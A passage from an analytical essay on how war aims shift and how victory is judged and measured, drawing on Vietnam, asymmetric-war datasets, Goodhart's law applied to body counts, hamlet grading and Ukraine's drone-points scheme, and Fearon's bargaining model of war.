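Scribner points out that Trump has always insisted on one objective, that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon. On this reading, he moved from bombing to diplomacy to economic pressure in pursuit of the same end. Trump's statements support this, but the aim was broad enough to fit almost any policy. Just Security notes that the administration went from trying to eliminate Iran's nuclear capability to seeking an agreement that would limit it, and "no nuclear weapon" describes both. In August, the blockade could serve the nuclear aim by forcing Iran to negotiate. If Trump no longer needs a deal, it is less clear how the blockade would prevent a bomb, except by leaving Iran with less money to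 build one.

The constant aim also does not explain Hormuz. Like Belgium in 1914, the open strait was something the United States valued but had no reason to fight for until Iran took it away. Iran's aims grew as well. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) finds that Iran's demands on uranium and missiles have changed little since before the war, but that it now also demands control of the strait. Just Security nevertheless says that Iran has had a consistent purpose, which is to resist, impose costs and negotiate from strength. That describes how Iran fights more than what it wants, and a government could do all three while its demands kept growing.

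### Telling adaptation from rationalisation

A government may revise a war aim because it has learned something about the war, which is adaptation, or so that what has already happened counts as success, which is rationalisation. Both often lead to a smaller aim, so the direction of the change is weak evidence of which one occurred.

How a government treats its old aim can help show whether it is rationalising a change. The American policy paper of May 1951 kept the goal of a unified Korea on record but said that the army would no longer pursue it, which made clear what Truman had given up. The White House statement of April 2026 left out regime change and surrender, and presented the shorter list as the original one. That looks like rationalisation, as does Trump's claim that an apology to other countries was the surrender he had demanded a day earlier.

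Another sign is whether the new aim changes what the armed forces do, and whether they could fail at it. Reopening Hormuz meets both conditions. By December the US military said it had guided more than 4,000 merchant ships out through the strait, and every attack on a tanker was evidence that the job was unfinished. Redefining regime change as the death of enough leaders required no new operation, and no later event could have shown that the aim had not been met.

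Public statements can mislead in either case, because leaders also use them to bargain. Trump may have demanded unconditional surrender while planning to settle for less. If so, he was neither adapting nor rationalising when he dropped the demand. Bethmann Hollweg's public and private aims differed for years, and historians can compare them because they have his papers. The equivalent American and Iranian records are still closed.

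## Winning battles and losing wars, and who judges the result

Tactical success means winning the fighting, and strategic success means achieving the war's political aim. An army can win most of its battles while its government loses the war, and Americans usually cite Vietnam as the example. In April 1975, days before North Vietnamese troops took Saigon, the US Army colonel Harry Summers told a North Vietnamese colonel named Tu that North Vietnam had never beaten the Americans on the battlefield. "That may be so," Tu answered, "but it is also irrelevant." Summers opened *On Strategy* (1982), his book on the American defeat, with this exchange.

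### Why the battles did not decide Vietnam

The United States sent combat troops to South Vietnam in 1965 and withdrew them in 1973. Its political aim was a viable, independent, non-communist South Vietnam. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) measures a state's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, and North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. Arreguín-Toft halves the American figure because strong states have commitments elsewhere, and the ratio is still about 49 to 1.

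American troops used this advantage well in open battle, destroying so many regular units that the North's leaders decided to avoid such battles unless the odds were heavily in their favour, and to put more resources into guerrilla war. Arreguín-Toft judges that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969, but the war went on for another four years.

One reason the United States could win battles in Vietnam and still lose the war is that it could not achieve its aims by force alone. In Rolling Thunder, a bombing campaign that ran from 1965 to 1968, it tried to hurt North Vietnam enough to make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Bombers could destroy bridges, but only the government in Hanoi could decide to give up the war. The bombing never led it to consider doing so, and reports by the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the military value of the destroyed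 targets at zero. Force could not give South Vietnam a capable government either. US Marines who lived and patrolled with village militias protected people from the guerrillas, but their success also showed villagers that their own government could not protect them.

The North also had an easier task, since it only had to keep fighting until the Americans left. In 1969 its leaders cut back their operations in the South and pulled some troops out, expecting American voters to force President Nixon to withdraw. Clausewitz had recommended much the same in Book I of *On War* to a state too weak to overthrow its enemy.

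Waiting works only if the stronger side gives up first. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that it usually will, because a small war threatens its opponent's survival but not its own. Arreguín-Toft objects that American leaders cared about South Vietnam far more than Mack's theory predicts, because they thought their credibility depended on it. He argues that they limited the war mainly because they feared China would intervene, and he attributes the North's resolve to nationalism and anger at the bombing. These are fair objections to predicting a state's resolve from its power. But Mack's argument requires only that the weaker side care more, and the objections don't show that the two sides cared equally.

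Some American victories also made new enemies. The army relied on artillery and air strikes, which killed civilians along with guerrillas and turned villagers against the government in Saigon. If a battalion kills ten guerrillas but its shells drive twelve villagers to join them, it has won the battle but faces a larger enemy. Similarly, the French used torture to defeat the insurgents in Algiers in 1957, but when the public found out, opposition to the war grew in France and resistance grew in Algeria. Algeria became independent in 1962.

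Tu's answer oversimplified a little, because the North did win the war on the battlefield. It conquered the South in 1975 with a conventional offensive, against an army that had lost its American air support. The earlier American victories no longer mattered because American forces had left. Analysts who agree that the fighting mattered disagree about which part of it did. Summers concluded that the US Army should have concentrated on keeping the North's regular forces out of the South. Others, such as Andrew Krepinevich, whom Arreguín-Toft cites, blame the army for never adapting to guerrilla war.

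### The Tet offensive

At the end of January 1968, during Tet, the lunar new year holiday, communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities across South Vietnam. In Saigon, a small squad broke into the grounds of the US embassy. The attackers hoped to set off a popular uprising, but none occurred. They lost tens of thousands of people and soon lost nearly everything they had taken, although the battle for the city of Hue lasted almost a month. The southern guerrillas never fully recovered.

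Many Americans nevertheless saw Tet as a defeat. Shortly before the offensive, General William Westmoreland, the American commander, had said that "the enemy's hopes are bankrupt". In February the television newsman Walter Cronkite told viewers that the war was stuck in a stalemate. On 31 March President Lyndon Johnson restricted the bombing, called for talks and announced that he would not run for re-election.

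Tet was a tactical failure for the side that started it, but it was also good evidence that the war would last much longer than the US government had led people to expect. Officials had been describing an enemy close to collapse, and that enemy had just attacked almost everywhere at once. The generals then asked for about 200,000 more troops. These events could make an American who knew who had won the battle think worse of the war, even without the press coverage that some people blame for turning a US victory into a defeat.

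The offensive probably also did less to turn the public against the war than people commonly think. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who called the war a mistake rose from 45% in December 1967 to 49% in March 1968. Officials in Washington changed their views more sharply.

### Weak winners since 1800

Arreguín-Toft examined 197 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was, by his measure, at least five times as powerful as the other. He took most of them from the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic list of wars. The weaker side won nearly 30% of the 197 wars, and its chances improved over time. In his appendix, the stronger side failed to win 4 of the 32 wars that began before 1850, and 23 of the 44 that began in 1950 or later and have a recorded result.

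He argues that these outcomes depend on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy targets the enemy's capacity to fight, and an indirect one targets its will. The stronger side can attack the enemy's army directly or use an indirect strategy he calls barbarism, such as murdering civilians or putting them in concentration camps. The weaker side can defend its territory directly or wage guerrilla war, which is indirect. When both sides use the same kind of strategy, he expects the weaker side to lose quickly because nothing protects it from the other's power. When their strategies differ, he expects the war to drag on until the stronger side's public or elite loses patience.

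The results fit this fairly well. Stronger sides won 76% of the wars in which the approaches matched, and weaker sides won 63% of the wars in which the approaches differed. Wars with matching approaches lasted an average of 2.7 years, compared with 4.9 years for the others.

The 63%, however, comes from only 22 wars in the appendix, and the stronger side failed to win 14 of them. Vietnam is not among the 22, although a footnote says Arreguín-Toft counted it as a war of differing approaches. One of his coding rules is also partly circular. He counts strategic bombing as barbarism if the attacker accepted civilian deaths after its own assessments had cast serious doubt on whether the campaign was working. Failing campaigns are therefore more likely to fall into the category he expects to fail.

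Strategy also seems unable to explain most of the change over time. If it did, the stronger side should have kept winning wars in which the two sides' approaches matched. By the appendix's coding, the stronger side failed to win 2 of the 30 such wars that began before 1850 and 12 of the 30 that began in 1950 or later.

Military power still matters. Arreguín-Toft himself finds that power alone accounts for most outcomes since 1800. Aronson, Huth and colleagues (2015) argue that military capability also helps to explain which rebels win civil wars. Other researchers had explained these wars mainly by the competition for civilians' loyalty.

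### Aims and armies

The political scientist Patricia Sullivan looks at what the stronger state was trying to achieve. Some aims need only brute force, such as seizing a piece of territory. Others depend on the target's compliance, such as making a government stop arming rebels. Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*, a profile of her research, gives the results of a 2008 article on interventions by major powers:

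| Kind of aim | Average length | Main objective attained |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable by brute force | 15 months | 75% |
| Dependent on the target's compliance | 36 months | under 50% |

Her explanation is that strong states are more likely to enter long, unsuccessful wars when they are unsure what it will take to achieve their aims. An attacker can estimate roughly how many troops it needs to take an airfield. It is much less able to estimate how much pain a government will bear before changing its policy, and that government has good reason to hide its limit. American leaders had this problem in Vietnam, where they spent years searching for the North's breaking point.

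The averages can't show that a government would have done better by choosing another aim, because governments don't choose their aims at random. They may try to compel an enemy mainly when they can't take what they want, and those wars might have gone badly anyway. A war is also hard to classify when its aim changes. In Korea, driving the northern army out of the South was close to a brute-force aim, but by 1952 the United States needed its enemies to accept terms for the return of prisoners.

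Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, argue that the machines that make modern armies strong also make them worse at defeating insurgents. They compiled data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and recorded whether the state defeated the rebels, met some of their demands or lost. States routinely won in the nineteenth century but did so less and less often in the twentieth. Lyall and Wilson attribute this mainly to the mechanisation of armies after the First World War. Soldiers who marched and bought or seized their food locally had to deal with the people around them, and so got to know them. Soldiers who travel in vehicles and get their supplies from a distant base learn much less about the population, so they find it harder to tell insurgents from civilians, and they punish the wrong people.

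The main difficulty is that much else changed after the First World War. In *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, MacDonald (2013) argues that the decisive change was political. Nineteenth-century empires had strong political will, willing local collaborators, little foreign opposition and the freedom to pick their battles, whereas twentieth-century empires faced apathetic publics at home, hostile superpowers abroad and a dwindling supply of collaborators. According to a summary by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, his statistical analysis found that governments were significantly more likely to lose colonial insurgencies fought after 1918.

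That result supports MacDonald, but Lyall and Wilson would predict it too, since colonial armies were also getting more vehicles after 1918. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare armies with different amounts of machinery in the same period. Lyall and Wilson did this on a small scale with two American divisions in Iraq in 2003–04, but the divisions served in different areas, so the comparison is only modest evidence about two centuries of war.

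### Score-keeping and match-fixing

All these studies assume that someone can say who won. In *Failing to Win* (2006), Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney examine how people reach that judgement. When people keep score, they compare what each side gained and lost and how far it achieved its aims, allowing for the importance and difficulty of those aims. Johnson and Tierney use "match-fixing" for influences that tilt the judgement away from the results. People may expect an easy victory and treat anything less as defeat, or remember one symbolic event and forget the rest of the war. Leaders and the media can also push them towards a verdict.

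Their cases include Tet and the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. Egypt and Syria attacked on Yom Kippur, and Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai, which Israel had captured in 1967. Within three weeks Israeli troops had crossed the canal the other way, surrounded an Egyptian army and pushed into Syria. Yet many Israelis regarded the war as a failure, and Prime Minister Golda Meir resigned the following spring. Egypt still celebrates crossing the canal as a victory.

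Johnson and Tierney think Israelis judged the 1973 war too harshly. After winning in six days in 1967, Israelis expected another easy victory, and the shock of the first days stayed with them. Egyptians had expected much less, so the successful crossing of the Suez Canal mattered more to them than the later defeats.

This is plausible, but scores based on aims could produce a similar verdict. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted above all to break the diplomatic deadlock over Sinai, and Egypt recovered the territory under a peace treaty signed in 1979. He could reasonably claim strategic success even though Israel had trapped one of his armies. Israelis had counted on their strength to deter an attack, and its failure to do so was alarming even to those who remembered the war accurately.

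To show that a judgement is biased, Johnson and Tierney need an unbiased score to compare it with, and someone has to decide whose aims count and how to weigh territory against lives. Their argument is most convincing when public opinion follows something with no bearing on the result. For example, a raid on an embassy's garden was easy for television crews to reach but was little evidence of who was winning in the countryside.

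### Putting a code on a war

Researchers who compile datasets have to reduce these arguments to a code. Correlates of War has codes for a winner, a loser, a compromise or tie, a stalemate, and a war that turned into another kind of war. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden distinguishes victories from peace agreements and ceasefires. It also has a category for conflicts that fall below its threshold of 25 battle deaths a year, which coders can use without having to name a winner.

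Arreguín-Toft codes a war as 1 if the stronger side won, and as 0 if the weaker side won, the war was a stalemate or it was still going on. Korea and Vietnam therefore both get a 0, although South Korea survived and South Vietnam did not. The share of wars that he says weak sides "won" also includes some that neither side won.

The 1973 war also gets a 0, but the appendix doesn't name the stronger side. Multiplying population by troops should make Israel the weaker side, so the 0 could record an Israeli victory. But Arreguín-Toft elsewhere uses Egypt's attack as an example of what weak states do when they start wars with strong ones. That would make Israel the stronger side, and the 0 would mean that Israel did not win.

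Several other entries could have gone the other way:

| War, with the appendix's dates | Did the stronger side win? | What another coder might count |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1895–98 | Yes | Spain lost Cuba in 1898, after the United States went to war with it. |
| Philippines, 1896–98 | No | Spain lost the Philippines in the same war with the United States. |
| Kenya, 1952–56 | Yes | Britain defeated the Mau Mau rebels, but Kenya became independent in 1963. |
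| East Timor, 1974–75 | No | Indonesia invaded in December 1975 and held the territory until 1999. |
| Tamil rebellion, 1983–90 | No | Sri Lanka's government destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009. |
| Chechnya, 1994–96 | No | Russia invaded again in 1999 and regained control. |

The entries for Cuba and the Philippines are hard to reconcile. Spain lost both colonies largely because of American intervention, so a coder could blame Spain for both losses or for neither. The other four entries depend on when the coder judges the outcome. A coder would have called East Timor an Indonesian success in 1980 and Chechnya a Russian failure in 1997, but would have had to change both answers later.

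How a study defines success can change its overall conclusions as well as how it classifies each conflict. Zhukov, who studied almost 200 insurgencies since 1804, finds that democracies are more likely than other governments to defeat insurgents. But whether the type of government is the strongest predictor of success depends on how strictly he defines success. The Women Also Know Stuff page *Patricia Sullivan* describes Sullivan's dataset, which is designed to measure how effective military force is as an instrument of policy and covers American, British, Chinese, French and Russian interventions between 1946 and 2003. Asking whether force served the intervening government's purpose is a sensible way to evaluate a policy, but it leaves out whether people in the target country were better off.

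Training a program on data like these also trains it on the coders' choices. A war's *z* depends on who judges it, which aims they use and when they decide, whereas AlphaZero's *z* for a finished game was the same whoever applied the rules and never changed afterwards. With so few wars, small changes in coding can matter a great deal. If a coder reversed three of the stronger side's 14 failures among Arreguín-Toft's 22 wars of differing approaches, the weaker side's success rate would fall from 64% to 50%.

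Researchers could instead give each war separate labels for whether each side achieved its original aims and its final aims, and repeat the labeling after one year and after twenty. A program trained on such data might predict that the cabinet would be pleased with an invasion within a year but that its successors would consider it a disaster. The cabinet would still have to decide which prediction to act on.

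## Measures of progress and how they fail

Commanders have to judge progress while a war is still being fought, because they must decide where to send troops next. Where there is a front line, they can at least see which way it is moving. American commanders in Vietnam rarely had one, because guerrillas and government officials often worked in the same villages. Nor could anyone observe from month to month whether South Vietnam was becoming a stable non-communist state, so the commanders used proxy measures. According to Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, the army favoured enemy dead, days of large-scale operations, ammunition fired, and the ratio of American to enemy deaths. The air force preferred sorties flown and tons of bombs dropped. Several of these measure only effort, so firing twice as many shells would count as twice as much progress even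 if the shells hit nothing.

### Four ways a proxy fails

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone rewards people or machines for raising it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

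Regressional failure occurs when a measure equals the true goal plus random noise, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a general ranks his districts by how far attacks have fallen and picks the best one as a model for the others. Part of that district's success is real and part is luck, perhaps because the local guerrillas were moving camp. If real progress and luck are normally distributed across districts with the same spread, a district that scores 10 points above the mean is, on average, only 5 points above it in real progress. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest form of failure to correct, since a statistician can discount high scores.

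Discounting helps less if a few of the errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that errors that follow a bell curve do only mild damage. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. A general who promotes the officer reporting the most kills may then be promoting the one who lied the most.

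Extremal failure occurs when a measure tracks progress within its usual range of values but not outside it. For example, a district with ten attacks a month is usually safer than one with thirty. But a district with none may be very safe, or insurgents may control it so completely that they have nobody left to attack.

In causal failure, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose officers notice that markets are busy where villages are secure, and start paying traders to open stalls. The number of stalls goes up, but the villages are no safer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the same problem in machine learning, where a learned score favours long answers because good answers tended to be long.

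Adversarial failure requires someone else with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In war, both subordinates and the enemy can exploit a measure. North Vietnam cut back its operations in 1969 to wait for the Americans to leave, so a falling number of attacks was poor evidence that it was giving up.

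### The body count

The American command in Vietnam hoped to reach a "crossover point", at which the communists would lose people faster than they could recruit them, so enemy deaths seemed a sensible measure of progress. After a fight, units counted or estimated the dead and reported the number to their headquarters, which passed combined totals up towards Saigon and Washington. Officers' careers depended on the numbers they reported, and some units gave soldiers leave for kills.

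When the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed American generals who had commanded in Vietnam, 61% said the body count was often inflated. Worse, the count could include dead civilians. Between December 1968 and May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division claimed nearly 10,900 enemy dead in the Mekong Delta but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies. An internal army report later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead were civilians.

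It is hard to show how many of these deaths the count caused, as opposed to heavy firepower in a crowded countryside. But Dell and Querubin report that the army's own general counsel looked into the accusation in 1970 and found "a certain inescapable logic" in it. They also cite a study of Colombia that found similar incentives led to civilian deaths.

The body count would have failed as a measure of progress even if it had been reported honestly. The communists started most of the firefights, so they could reduce their losses by fighting less. The crossover point also depended on recruitment as well as deaths, so an operation could add to the body count and still move the crossover point further away if it also increased recruitment.

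### Grading hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System, which the United States and South Vietnam began in 1967, was a more careful attempt to measure security. At first, American district advisers gave each hamlet a letter from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), using their own judgement. Two studies in 1968 found that the letters did not always match conditions, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design something more objective. From July 1969, advisers and their staff answered 169 monthly or quarterly questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, and a mainframe computer turned the answers into a grade:

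1. The program sorted most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic, it began by treating the five grades as equally likely.
2. It updated these probabilities with each answer by Bayes' rule, using a table of how likely a hamlet of each grade was to produce that answer.
3. It gave an A 5 points, a B 4, and so on down to 1 for an E, and calculated the average number of points, weighted by the probabilities.
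4. It rounded this average to the nearest whole number.
5. It combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one grade was left. When it combined two scores, it took their average and rounded down.

If *k* is the number of points for a grade and *a* is the first answer, steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$P(k \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} P(a \mid j)}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,P(k \mid a)$$

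Suppose the answer is "no attacks this month", and the table gives that answer a probability of 0.9 in an A hamlet, 0.7 in a B, 0.5 in a C, 0.3 in a D and 0.1 in an E. The score is 3.8, which rounds to a B. Two more answers with the same probabilities would raise the score to 4.45, which is still a B but close to an A.

The system was less objective than it looked. To get probabilities for at least one topic, the designers surveyed officers, whose estimates varied widely, then dropped the outliers and averaged the rest. Staff also collected no answers from communist-controlled hamlets, about 3% of the total.

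### What the rounding revealed about bombing

Air force planners considered a hamlet's final grade, among other things, when they chose targets for pre-planned strikes, but they never saw the unrounded scores. Two hamlets with almost identical answers could therefore get different grades and different amounts of bombing. Dell and Querubin compared such hamlets to estimate the effects of the bombing. Simply comparing bombed hamlets with unbombed ones would have been misleading, because planners may have bombed places where the insurgency was already growing.

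Dell and Querubin reconstructed the unrounded scores from surviving computer tapes and the original probability tables. They then compared about 12,000 hamlets on either side of the thresholds between grades. Being just below a threshold raised the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, when the average was 28%. From this difference they estimated the effect of going from no strikes to the average level for the rest of the American war:

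| Outcome | Estimated change, in percentage points | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Active village guerrilla squad | +27 | 38% |
| Active communist political organisation | +25 | 25% |
| Communist attack during the month | +9 | 16% |
| Local government collects taxes | −25 | 70% |
| Access to primary school | −16 | 88% |

Bombing appears to have strengthened the insurgents and weakened the government it was supposed to help. It also lowered the hamlet's next score, which made more bombing likely.

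Two checks make the result more credible. In 1969, when the computer calculated the scores but nobody distributed them, falling below a threshold had no effect on bombing. Later, bombing did not jump at the threshold between C and D, and security showed no clear jump there either.

The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Dell and Querubin's standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 5 to 49 points for guerrilla squads, and the range for attacks includes zero. The estimates also apply only to hamlets where the grade changed the decision to bomb, which excludes targets that planners would have bombed anyway because they had detailed intelligence. Much of the outcome data comes from the same questionnaires as the grades, and advisers may have slanted their answers. However, military records and opinion surveys show similar patterns.

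The hamlet grades failed differently from the body count. Field staff would have struggled to push a hamlet over a threshold because the probability tables were secret, and the scores fell when bombing made hamlets less safe, as they should have. Planners went wrong in how they used the grades. A low grade was reasonable evidence that insurgents were strong in a hamlet, but not that bombing would weaken them. Dell and Querubin cite the historian Gregory Daddis, who similarly blames officials for relying on summary statistics without working out what they implied about their policies.

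### Afghanistan

In a 2010 audit, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a US official whose job included checking American measures of progress, found that the coalition's ratings of Afghan army and police units overstated what the units could do. The ratings relied heavily on inputs such as staff and equipment, and units with the top rating often could not maintain it. Payrolls were unreliable too, because some commanders invented "ghost" soldiers and pocketed their pay.

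The American command also estimated how many of the country's roughly 400 districts the Afghan government controlled or influenced. SIGAR's reports show this share falling from 72% in November 2015 to 54% in October 2018. The command then stopped producing the estimates and told SIGAR they were of limited value for the commander's decisions. That may have been true, since a district could count as controlled when the government held little more than its main town. But the command dropped the measure after three years of bad news and left the public without a comparable one. John Sopko, who led SIGAR, complained in 2021 that the military had kept changing its tests of the Afghan forces to make success easier to show, and had then classified the results.

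In *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), a study for the research organisation RAND, Ben Connable doubts that better numbers would have solved the problem. He argues that a central headquarters cannot understand a counterinsurgency by adding up standard measures, because the same number means different things in different places. Twelve attacks a month is an improvement in a valley that used to have forty but a setback in one that used to have none, and a national total hides the difference. Connable proposes that each level of command write its own assessment, explain whatever numbers it finds locally useful, and send the assessment up with the lower-level reports attached. This would preserve the context, but written reports can be as over-optimistic as ratings, and a legislature would find a fall from 72% to 54% harder to notice in them.

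### Ukraine's points for drone units

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus is about as close as an army has come to an explicit reward function. A drone unit films a strike and uploads the video to the army's battlefield software. Specialists at Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, check the video and award points, which the unit spends in an online store on drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) values the National Guard's 1.7 million points at $195 million, or about $115 a point.

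The government now keeps the point values secret, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), but journalists had already reported many of them. The values below come from Shevko (2025), The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025) and Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*:

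| Target | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Tank | 40 points in an early list, 8 by August 2025 |
| Infantryman | 6 at first, 12 from September 2025 |
| Drone operator | 25 in 2025; twice an infantryman's value under a rule of April 2026 |
| Soldier captured with a drone | 120 by November 2025 |
| Jet-powered attack drone | Five times the value of a piston-engined one, from December 2026 |

If these figures are right, a tank went from being worth nearly seven infantrymen to two-thirds of one. In the meantime, Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front, where drones quickly destroyed them, and was sending small groups of infantry forward instead. The point values are an example of *R*ₜ, a victory condition that changes over time, and ministers rewrite them on purpose. The points can also change which strategy is best for a unit, whereas the extra rewards for the Generals.io agent largely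 cancelled out over a game.

Supporters say the scheme moves units towards targets the general staff cares about. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses lessons for a drone regiment, said in Business Insider's *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026) that it "absolutely" does. Kateryna Stepanenko, of the Institute for the Study of War, said units now have a reason to hunt trucks more than 100 kilometres behind the front as well as nearby targets. Units also get the equipment they want, and the videos help the ministry learn which drones work.

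Ukrainian officials told The Guardian that drone teams in the scheme killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024, partly because of the higher reward for hitting infantry. But the number of units taking part rose from 95 in August to 400 by early November, and Russia was exposing more infantry anyway. Nobody seems to have compared similar units with and without the new rewards, so the scheme's effect is unknown.

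Some soldiers say the scheme distorts how units fight. One told the BBC, in *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits and would attack already disabled vehicles to earn points. Commanders who spoke to The Guardian said that orders come first, even when the target is worth few points, and that the competition stops when Russia launches an offensive. Both accounts could be true of different units. Mykhailo Fedorov, now defence minister, has called the scheme a "self-reinforcing cycle", because units that kill more get more drones to kill with. This rewards skill, but it probably also favours units that face many Russians over those guarding a quiet but important sector.

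The scheme had become very large by late 2026. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that monthly drone hits rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October, and that the store had delivered more than 774,000 items by November. Units had ordered over $2 billion of equipment, according to a Euromaidan Press report on the store (Mukhina, 2026). Averre points out that a hit does not necessarily destroy its target. The footage also helps train AI systems to recognise targets, so the point values may influence which targets appear most often in the training data.

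Video makes Ukraine's count much more reliable than the one in Vietnam, but Ukraine, too, is aiming for a crossover point. In January 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky set a goal of about 50,000 Russian losses a month, which he said would exceed the number of reinforcements Russia could send. In April, according to The Washington Post, Ukraine counted more than 35,200 killed or incapacitated, and Fedorov said that for five months in a row Russia had lost more troops than it could mobilise. Analysts told the newspaper that such losses make it hard for Russia to build up reserves. But some of the wounded may return to the front, and Franz-Stefan Gady, of the Center for a New American Security, said that the Russian force was not shrinking significantly and that Russia would not run out of men.

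### Measures that informed good decisions

The political scientist Scott Sigmund Gartner has a more favourable view of wartime numbers. In *Strategic Assessment in War* (1997), he argues that organisations at war cannot take in everything, so they watch a few "dominant indicators" and reconsider their strategy when one starts to change much faster than before. One of his cases is Britain's campaign against German submarines in the First World War. In April 1917, submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of merchant shipping, far more than in any earlier month. The Admiralty had long resisted escorting merchant ships in convoys, but it began to do so within weeks, and losses fell.

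Gartner makes a good case that indicators affect what organisations do, but a measure can affect decisions without improving them. The hamlet grades influenced where bombs fell. The Admiralty had a bad measure alongside its good one. It published a weekly count of about 2,500 ships arriving in British ports and as many leaving, which made convoys look impossible to organise. The count included small coastal craft, and an officer who checked it found that only 120 to 140 ocean-going ships arrived each week.

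The tonnage figure was useful mainly because the Admiralty could not easily improve it except by saving ships, since shipowners and insurers knew when they had lost one. Britain also depended on imported food, so shipping losses were closely tied to the danger the government feared. An American battalion in Vietnam, by contrast, could raise its body count by exaggerating or by killing farmers, and even an accurate count was weak evidence of whether South Vietnam could survive on its own.

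By this standard, Ukraine's points are a good measure of hits and a weaker measure of progress in the war. Two videos of a burning truck are hard to fake, and the ministry can change the points for a kind of target as its importance changes. But the points don't measure Russia's willingness to go on fighting. Even with a perfect count of casualties, Ukraine would still have to guess how many more Moscow would accept before it preferred a settlement.

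## How wars end: bargaining over beliefs

A government usually knows better than its enemy how many casualties it will accept, and it has good reason to exaggerate the number. Political scientists have built a theory of war around such problems. They treat war as bargaining, in which the fighting changes what each side expects to get by continuing. In this theory, a war can end without an agreed victory condition, as soon as both sides prefer the same settlement to more fighting.

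### Why a deal should always exist

The standard version of the model comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995). Suppose states A and B both claim a territory worth 100, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability *p*, and the war costs A *c*<sub>A</sub> and B *c*<sub>B</sub>, in the same units as the territory's value.

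On average, A gets 100*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from a war, so it will not accept a smaller share than that. B gets 100(1 − *p*) − *c*<sub>B</sub>, so it will let A have at most 100*p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement that gives A a share *x* to a war if

$$100p - c_A < x < 100p + c_B$$

The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs of fighting, so such a settlement exists whenever war is costly. In Fearon's example, two players dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

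A's strength affects where the range lies, but not whether one exists. So a state's expectation of gain doesn't fully explain why it attacked, since it could have gained more by taking a deal and saving the cost of the war. Fearon thinks many familiar explanations of war don't account for this.

The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the prize. Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide, but Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because states can add money or other issues to a deal. President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even when the prize is indivisible, there are agreements that both sides prefer to fighting. But a state that lost a lottery for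 a throne might go to war anyway.

### A worked example

Now suppose that A and B disagree about A's chance of winning. A puts it at 0.8 and B puts it at 0.5, and each expects the war to cost it 10. A wants at least 70 and B offers at most 60, so they fight. The fighting is harder than A expected, and A's army is better than B expected.

| | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A accepts | Most B concedes |
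|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the battles | 0.8 | 0.5 | 70 | 60 |
| After the battles | 0.7 | 0.6 | 60 | 70 |

Both sides now prefer any share for A between 60 and 70 to more fighting. They still disagree about who would win, but by less. If *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the two estimates of A's chance, there is room for a deal when

$$100(p_A - p_B) < c_A + c_B$$

With total costs of 20, the estimates have to come within 0.2 of each other. This formula includes only future costs, unlike Clausewitz's rule, which also included past effort. Higher expected costs can also open the bargaining range. If each side had expected costs of slightly more than 15 at the start, both would have accepted a split of 65 to 35 without a battle.

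The war in the example ends because A's demand has fallen within B's limit, not because A has reached some score. Suppose A had started at 0.95 and the same battles had lowered its estimate to 0.85. It would still have demanded 75, more than B's limit of 70, and the war would have continued with the same towns captured and the same number of dead. If A and B settle at 65, they get a division they could have agreed on before the war, minus what they spent on fighting.

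### Why the two sides can't just compare notes

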